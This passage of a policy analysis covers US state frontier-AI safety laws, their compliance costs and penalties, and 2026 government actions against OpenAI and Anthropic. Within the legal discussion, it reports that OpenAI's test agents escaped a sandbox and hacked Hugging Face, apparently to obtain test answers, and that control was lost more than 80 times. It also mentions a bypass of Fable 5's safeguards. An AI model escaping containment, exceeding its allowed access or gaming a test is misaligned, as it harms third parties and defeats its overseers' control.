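| Transparency report with each new model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes, and the company must follow it |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Same |
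| Summaries of risk from internal use | No | Normally every three months, to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation; notice of rights | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None under the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework is the most important of these documents. In it, a company explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the model from theft. The dangers covered are incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Companies choose their own rules but must follow them.

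The law requires little of a startup that crosses only the computing threshold. Most of the facts in its report would be on its website anyway, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use it to fine a smaller one that skips the report. But employees who suffer retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Late amendments narrowed that group, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

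A revenue threshold does not count money raised from investors, so a laboratory with $2 billion in investment and no product on sale would owe only the basic duties, even if its model were as dangerous as any other. The EU's cap on fines for small firms has the same weakness.

### The vetoed SB 1047

SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which passed both houses of the California legislature in 2024. SB 1047 applied to models that crossed a computing threshold and cost at least $100 million to train. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), developers of these models would have had to test them for safety, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut them down promptly. The bill would also have made developers liable for catastrophes.

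Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that critics had also called the shutdown duty technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. That was a serious objection for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

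SB 1047's cost threshold would have treated some startups more harshly than SB 53 does. A company that raised $200 million and spent $150 million of it on one model would have owed the full set of duties even with no revenue. But a cost threshold also exempts larger models as chips get cheaper. If the price of computing halved, a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million and fall outside SB 1047 but remain covered by SB 53.

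Lawmakers also weakened SB 53 before passing it. A mid-2025 version required outside audits from 2030, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law does not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) links the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee describes the revenue threshold as a way to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Large companies also gained from the lobbying, since they would have had to pay for the audits.

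### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally closer to SB 1047. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a June 2025 version with the $100 million training-cost threshold, regular audits and a ban on releasing "unreasonably" risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments replaced the old definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

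Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
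| Revenue line for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Notable feature | Incident reports within 15 days | Incident reports within 72 hours; a regulator can write detailed rules | Annual independent audits |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard, while Levi and colleagues see another piece of the state patchwork that business groups complain about. The first view seems closer to the truth here, because a developer can probably use most of one framework in all three states, and the companies that have to check for differences all have more than $500 million in revenue.

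### Covered companies and models

There appears to be no official list of covered companies. The clearest cases are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which has taken over xAI. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four nonprofit groups, names those five as the "Frontier AI Companies". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that the same developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

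A company may publish a safety framework even if the law doesn't cover it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with such policies as of December 2025, including startups such as Magic and Cohere that published theirs voluntarily. The list also includes Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are far above the law's revenue threshold. Whether the law covers them therefore depends on how much computing power they have used to train their own models, which outsiders can only estimate.

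According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had crossed 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected other major laboratories to follow soon. The number of covered models will probably grow faster than the number of covered companies, since each company releases several models a year. SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

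More startups will probably cross the computing threshold as prices fall. Assuming the cost of an operation halves every two years, the $140 million training run would cost $35 million in four years. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that falling costs could bring more developers under the law. Most of these startups would still be below the revenue threshold and so avoid the expensive duties.

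Some risky models fall below the computing threshold. The Carnegie Endowment gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models SB 53 would not have covered. US government tests had found those models far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What compliance costs

The only available estimate of the work involved in complying is weak. Rinehart, a critic of the New York bill, used several leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need under the June 2025 version. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The highest first-year estimate is well over what one full-time employee works in a year.

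At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000.

| Compared with | Amount | First-year cost as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A training run at the computing line | $140 million | 0.15–0.4% |
| Revenue at the revenue line | $500 million | 0.04–0.11% |
| Revenue of a much larger developer | $20 billion | 0.001–0.003% |

Compliance takes a larger share of revenue from smaller covered companies, but the cost is small for all of them. By the 2021 EU estimate, a ten-person maker of high-risk AI would face roughly the same cost, which could be a tenth of its revenue. California avoids this problem by not requiring companies that small to do the work.

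Rinehart's estimate includes the audits that New York later dropped, but it can hardly include the safety tests, which take whole teams. The largest companies already run such tests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg Law that covered companies were "basically already doing these things" (*AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law*, 2025). Alex Bores, who wrote the New York bill, made a similar argument in its favor. A newcomer that crosses both thresholds would have more to set up.

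Audits could change these figures. If an Illinois audit cost a hypothetical $2 million, that would equal 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold and 0.01 percent for one with $20 billion in revenue.

### Whether a $1 million fine can deter

A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the same share as Amazon's privacy fine in Luxembourg. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.005 percent, which is 26 minutes of revenue and equivalent to a $2.50 fine for someone with an income of $50,000.

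A fine this small can't do much to delay a launch. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could finish a missing risk assessment by delaying a model for a week, and the delay cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue. It would lose about $3.8 million, more than the maximum fine for three violations.

The total could rise if the state counted many violations. SB 53 ties each penalty to severity but doesn't specify whether, for instance, each day without a required document counts as a new violation. Earlier versions of the RAISE Act had much higher penalties. The June 2025 text set them at 5 to 15 percent of computing costs, or $50 million to $150 million for a $1 billion training run. A later version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which the 2026 amendments cut to $1 million and $3 million. Under the EU AI Act, the maximum penalty for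 a company with $20 billion in revenue is $600 million.

Covered companies have other reasons to comply, including bad publicity and the risk that a plaintiff will use a breach against them in another case. These probably matter more than the fine, but they work only if outsiders can tell that a company has broken its own framework. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical limits or genuinely independent audits.

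### Startups' objections

Startups that never train a large model can still pay for these laws indirectly, because their suppliers may pass on the cost. Even on Rinehart's highest estimate, a developer that spread the $562,000 cost over $20 billion in sales would charge a customer who spends $100,000 a year less than $3 extra. Delays matter more, because a startup built on one company's model could lose sales if its supplier postponed an upgrade to finish an assessment. There is no good evidence yet on how often that happens.

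Companies that modify large models have had more reason for concern. Rinehart wrote that New York's original rules extended to models built on top of covered ones. SB 53's definition of a frontier model also counts the computing power used for the original training as well as for later changes, so a lightly tuned open-weight model might qualify. But a startup that only does the tuning is probably not covered, because the definition of a frontier developer requires that the company itself "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold. New York's amended law likewise excludes firms that only use or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

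The thresholds could also be lowered, and David Sacks has already objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25. SB 53's findings include the possibility that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The sponsors protected startups by barring the department from changing the definitions itself and requiring it to aim the full duties at "well-resourced" developers. In New York, a regulator has more direct power to shape the rules.

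Some observers worry that companies will stay just below a threshold to avoid the law's requirements, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. This seems unlikely at the $500 million revenue threshold, where the estimated paperwork costs are about 0.1% of sales. It is more plausible at the computing threshold, because developers can choose the size of a training run.

### Complaints against OpenAI

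The first public complaint under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for safeguards to keep models at that level from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

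OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which tests suggested it could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company admitted the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. A law that lets companies write their own rules also lets them argue that those rules did not require a given safeguard, and vaguer rules make that argument stronger.

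In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached California's AI safety law at least three times. In May OpenAI had published a new framework that promised to place each model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk tiers for them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied and had assessed the models under an older framework. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. This complaint is stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. Even so, three maximum fines would total $3 million, about 0.02 percent of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue.

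Between the two complaints, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a much smaller company that hosts open-source models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Another covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, said Newsom should have signed the latter.

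The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating the February complaint. In late September it subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, while monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When the state sued OpenAI in November over the hack, the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

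### Choices California has yet to make

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on applying SB 53, identifies three early choices: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and another at the state office that receives the incident reports.

SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer coverage definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. The revenue threshold meets the first criterion fairly well because it uses the previous year's sales. The computing threshold is harder for outsiders to check because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used.

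More detailed frameworks would make breaches easier to prove, which would help most against large companies with good lawyers, but they would also raise fixed costs for a developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold. Wider incident reporting would also affect developers with little revenue, because the reporting duty applies to every frontier developer. If California lowered the reporting threshold to cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, a startup that had trained one very large model would need staff to detect and report them too.

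According to Moses, Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 told state agencies to recommend policies by 16 November on mandatory outside verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. The proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies, as Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. An embedded auditor is a largely fixed cost, so the bill's effect on startups will depend on whether the auditor requirement remains limited to companies above the $500 million line.

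## Government action against frontier developers in 2026

Governments put heavy pressure on frontier developers in 2026, but they relied on consumer law, nuisance law, export rules and voluntary agreements instead of the new safety statutes. These actions are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI rules bind only small actors, although none had led to a fine by early December.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

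In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks and put the models in an isolated test environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

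OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

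Bonta makes two main claims. One is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the safety or rights of a whole community. The other is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models in secure, constantly monitored environments. In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

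The state wants civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and cooperated with Bonta's office.

OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, but Bonta's suit names only OpenAI. Four nonprofit groups accused all five of the largest developers under the same consumer law in a complaint that Platkin LLP drew up four days earlier. However, only OpenAI's incident is known to have involved hundreds of agents and a days-long attack on another company.

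### Why California used general law

SB 53 could play a part in the case even though the complaint's caption doesn't cite it, because California's Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

SB 53's reporting duty didn't help, because the state had already said the attack fell below its reporting threshold. KQED notes that the duty also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A spokesperson for the state's emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

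SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their own published safety frameworks seems more relevant, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But he would have to show that those policies were part of the published framework. Under general law, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. Such an order would matter far more to the company than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

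Penalties under general law are hard to predict because the Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the maximum would be $200,000. It would be $2.5 billion, or about a fifth of OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue, if the court instead counted a hypothetical one million misled customers. Profits could be just as hard to calculate, because OpenAI as a whole lost money that year.

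General law also has no revenue or computing threshold. Bonta could bring the same nuisance claim against a ten-person startup whose agents broke into another company, and the startup might not survive the legal fees. SB 53 exempts such a firm from most safety duties but doesn't protect it from such a suit.

OpenAI once opposed California's SB 53 but has now asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow because it includes only model conduct that could get past another party's security and compromise confidential information. It would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a model's attack on OpenAI's own systems alone.

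### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The US Commerce Department acted much faster against Anthropic. On 12 June it barred the company from giving any foreign national, including those living in the US, access to its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review reports that the department sent it in secret under Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations and Bloomberg published it four days later. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The government had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Lawfare it had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

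It isn't clear that the rules allow this. Shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export, but the Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is one too. Just Security notes that the department already had the power to send such letters, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The government believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow, that the risks were no different from those of models already on the market, and that the weakness didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the letter came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House.

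Anthropic worked with the department to get the order lifted. After two weeks the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the licence requirement entirely on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

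The government lifted its restrictions in return for commitments from Anthropic, but it could still reimpose the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out that the letter lifting them sets no criteria for bringing them back and doesn't guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

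Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the administration. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models after it refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, the first US company to be given that label, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic took the dispute to a federal appeals court. The export order may therefore reflect bad relations as well as a security concern, so it is weaker evidence of how the government would treat another developer.

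### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation began that summer and relies on the FTC's existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which it had also used against DoNotPay and other small sellers.

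Later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC has announced no charges against either company.

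Most of the small defendants in the FTC's earlier AI cases settled, but Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to make the agency go through its slow two-step process for winning refunds, so any payment could be far off. A long investigation would still take up their executives' time.

### Pre-release review and the White House accord

The federal government also asked frontier developers to submit to checks voluntarily. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that President Trump first delayed an executive order on advanced AI releases, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. A slimmer order in June called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing.

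The export order against Anthropic came soon afterwards. In *License to Model* (2026), the law firm HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be after that. A developer that refuses a request now knows the government can take its model off the market the same day. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, so outsiders can't tell what developers have to do to pass the review.

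On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

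Breaking a voluntary promise carries no fine of its own, but a regulator could treat it as deception once the company has told the public that an outside auditor checks its models. Bonta's case against OpenAI is based partly on statements of this kind.

### Costs without fines

None of the four actions had produced a final penalty by early December, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had paid one as a result. By contrast, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, a small British company, £55,000 over its nudify site.

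| Action | Legal basis | Effect so far | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Nuisance and consumer law | Lawsuit just under four months after disclosure | None |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Export Administration Regulations | Two models offline the same day; controls lifted after 18 days | None |
| FTC investigation | Ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Demands for documents and testimony | None |
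| Pre-release review and accord | Voluntary | Limited first release of GPT-5.6; auditors due by 31 December | None |

Fines are a poor measure of these actions, though, because a developer also loses sales when it has to withdraw a model. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue loses a tenth of its sales for 18 days, while most customers use its older models instead. It would lose about $99 million, or 99 times the maximum fine for one SB 53 violation. Anthropic's actual loss isn't public and could be larger or smaller, but the company could evidently bear it. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

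The controls also hurt Anthropic's customers. Spencer Fane notes that businesses using the models had no notice of the controls and no say in how the government lifted them. A startup whose only product ran on Fable 5 would have lost 18 days of sales, or about 5 percent of a year's revenue, unless it could switch to another model. A large company would more likely have had a second supplier. Action against a frontier developer can therefore hurt small firms that were not involved in the problem.

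The other costs are probably smaller. Lawyers for a large investigation and a state lawsuit might cost tens of millions of dollars, well under 1 percent of OpenAI's revenue. A court order could hurt OpenAI far more. If a judge told the company to stop testing its strongest models until it could contain them, it might fall months behind its competitors.

### Informal pressure and statutes

Federal pressure changed developers' behaviour faster than the safety laws have. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in one evening. SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with it.

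Outside audits offer the clearest comparison between state law and the accord. Two attempts to require them in California failed, and the Illinois requirement doesn't start until January 2028. The accord's audit deadline is a year earlier, only three months after the companies signed.

The accord and the export controls were fast partly because they left out what makes a statute slow. Illinois had to define who is covered and what an auditor does, and a company can challenge those definitions in court. The accord binds only those who signed it, and the government can change or abandon it without a vote. The government can also lift export controls as quickly as it imposes them. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models were back in less than three weeks. No published rule specifies what another company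 must do to avoid the same order.

Developers also have some control over what voluntary checks find. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let researchers from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Bonta's subpoenas are broader, but he says OpenAI has mostly avoided answering them.

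### Scrutiny and bargaining power

No small firm is known to have faced a similar combination of actions. OpenAI simultaneously faced a state lawsuit, an FTC investigation and at least eight other states' suits over chatbot harm. Anthropic had its main products shut down without a hearing, whereas the FTC gave sellers of get-rich schemes a complaint they could contest. On this evidence, frontier developers now face the closest government scrutiny of any AI companies.

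Frontier developers also have a say in the terms of their regulation. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic personally when he lifted the controls. OpenAI proposed its own amendment to the law it is accused of breaking. Both companies support a federal AI bill now before Congress (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Small firms also negotiate with regulators, but usually over how much to pay and what to stop selling. Rytr, for example, had to give up its review generator for a year.

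Governments watch frontier developers most closely because their models could do the most damage, but they also bargain with these developers because they want the models. Officials described Fable 5 as a security risk in June and let it back on the market in July. An agency has no such reason to compromise with a startup whose product it doesn't need.

However, Anthropic's agreement with the government didn't give it much security, because the terms are private and the government can reverse them. A small firm that settles with the FTC at least gets a published order with fixed obligations. Smaller developers may be worse off than either, because they had no part in Anthropic's agreement and can't use its terms as a guide. Spencer Fane says the other frontier developers are in "regulatory limbo".

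### Whether smaller labs could comply

A smaller lab could obey an order like the one to Anthropic, since switching off a model costs nothing in itself, but surviving the order would be harder. Anthropic could sell its older models in the meantime, whereas a lab with only one model would lose all its revenue.

Keeping the model online for Americans only would take a system for checking users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. Building such a system is largely a fixed cost, and Anthropic evidently didn't have one ready. A lab would also lose staff from work on its own model. If eight of its 20 researchers were foreign nationals, those eight would have to stop until the government made an exception, which took two weeks in Anthropic's case.

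A 30-day review before release would also burden a small lab more. A lab with $60 million in cash and costs of $5 million a month would spend a twelfth of its cash during the review, while OpenAI can keep selling its existing models as the government reviews the next one. An outside auditor at a hypothetical $2 million a year would cost a lab with $20 million in annual revenue 10 percent of that revenue. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 could have a similar effect if it applied to every developer above the computing threshold, because a company needs specialist staff to monitor models during training, whatever its revenue.

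So far the government has made these demands only of very large companies. The voluntary review is meant for top models, and all six companies that agreed to hire auditors are far above SB 53's revenue threshold. But the government can send an "is informed" letter to a company of any size, including a small lab with a dangerous model. If the lab had already released the model's weights, it couldn't comply with a recall.

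## What the cases share, and whether safety rules would repeat it

The table shows which group fared worse on each of the five measures. "Firm" means the evidence comes from broad data, public records or the text of a law, "fair" means several documented examples, and "weak" means one example, an untested estimate or an inference. In the last column, "large" means the law spares small firms. A dash means there is no evidence yet.

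| Case | Compliance cost | Penalty relative to revenue | Chance of being pursued | Ability to contest or delay | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright (Ross, Anthropic) | Small, weak | Unclear | Unclear | Small, fair | None |
| GDPR | Small, fair | Small, weak | Large, firm | Small, fair | Almost none |
| Misleading AI claims | Small, weak | Small, weak | Small, fair | Small, fair | None |
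| Invented court citations | Small, weak | Small, fair | Small, weak | – | None |
| Companion chatbots | Small, weak | Unclear | Large, weak | Small, fair | None |
| Sexual deepfakes | – | Small, weak | Large, fair | Unclear | EU fine cap only |
| EU AI Act | Small, weak | Varies by duty | – | – | Large, firm |
| Colorado's AI law | Small, weak | Small, weak | – | Small, fair | None since 2026 |
| Frontier safety laws | Large, firm | Large, firm | Large, fair | – | Large, firm |
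| Government action in 2026 | Large, fair | – | Large, firm | Small, weak | None |

Small firms were less able to contest or delay a case in all six rows with a clear answer. Compliance cost them more, relative to their size, in seven of nine rows, but the evidence is weak in six of those seven. Critics of AI rules usually complain about compliance costs, but the evidence that small firms are at a disadvantage in litigation is stronger. Authorities and plaintiffs were more likely to pursue large firms in five of seven rows.

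Some cases don't fit this pattern. The Federal Trade Commission has brought its AI cases mostly against small sellers. Anthropic paid a larger share of its revenue to settle a copyright suit than any big company in the table paid in a fine. Clearview and the hidden operators of nudify services escaped enforcement by staying out of reach, which doesn't require a legal budget. xAI's suit against Colorado paused enforcement for small firms as well as for xAI.

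### When each group fares worse

Small firms fare worse when a law sets the same duties for everyone and most of the cost is fixed. The GDPR and the EU's high-risk rules largely meet both conditions.

Private lawsuits are a separate problem, because a plaintiff may have good reason to sue a small firm and damages don't shrink with its revenue. A suit can also scare off investors, as seems to have happened to Ross and Character.AI. Slow appeals favour firms that can stay in business while they wait.

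Large firms fare worse than small ones under thresholds, turnover-based fines and public attention. Thresholds are the most reliable of the three. Turnover-based fines have produced the largest penalties, but companies have so far paid little of the money. Public attention led xAI to change Grok within weeks, without a fine.

The frontier safety laws rely on thresholds, so they put nearly all of their compliance cost on large developers. They don't make it easier for a small firm to fight a lawsuit.

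### The argument that safety rules protect incumbents

The frontier safety laws passed so far seem unlikely to shut out new competitors, but stricter ones could. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps rivals out. This is the classic form of regulatory capture, in which an industry turns rules to its own benefit at the public's expense.

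Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, apply the idea to startups in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They write that startups that become dominant try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by getting laws that newcomers can't cope with. They argue that startups can't easily respond because they have much less presence in Washington than big companies. Matt Perault, who runs the firm's AI policy work, told Lawfare that large and small companies don't bear compliance costs in the same way. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he said some companies the firm invests in might not have a general counsel. The firm does want some regulation, and its *Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* calls for a federal standard.

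Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* replies that the firm is protecting its investments from the Federal Trade Commission's action against fraud. This is a fair warning about the firm's motive, but it doesn't address the argument about fixed costs.

Two AI researchers make a narrower argument about open-weight models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review in 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open source and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". That year Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as Futurism reported. He later said Anthropic was using questionable studies to get rules that would disadvantage open models,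 according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Meta was releasing open-weight models when LeCun made the first accusation, so his employer had a stake in the outcome.

David Sacks also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. He repeated the charge in August 2026, saying the company uses fear to get rules that only it can easily follow (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

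The open-weight version of the argument is harder to answer. A revenue threshold doesn't settle it, because no open-weight developer, however rich, could obey an order to withdraw a dangerous model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees this loss of control as a safety problem, while supporters of open weights see it as a strength. So the disagreement is partly about how dangerous such models are. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) judged in July 2026 that an open model able to carry out hacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos could, was probably only months away. If that is right, a safety rule could be justified and still help closed developers.

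Large developers are divided on this. Axios's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic didn't sign, though Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban.

### The reply from supporters of frontier rules

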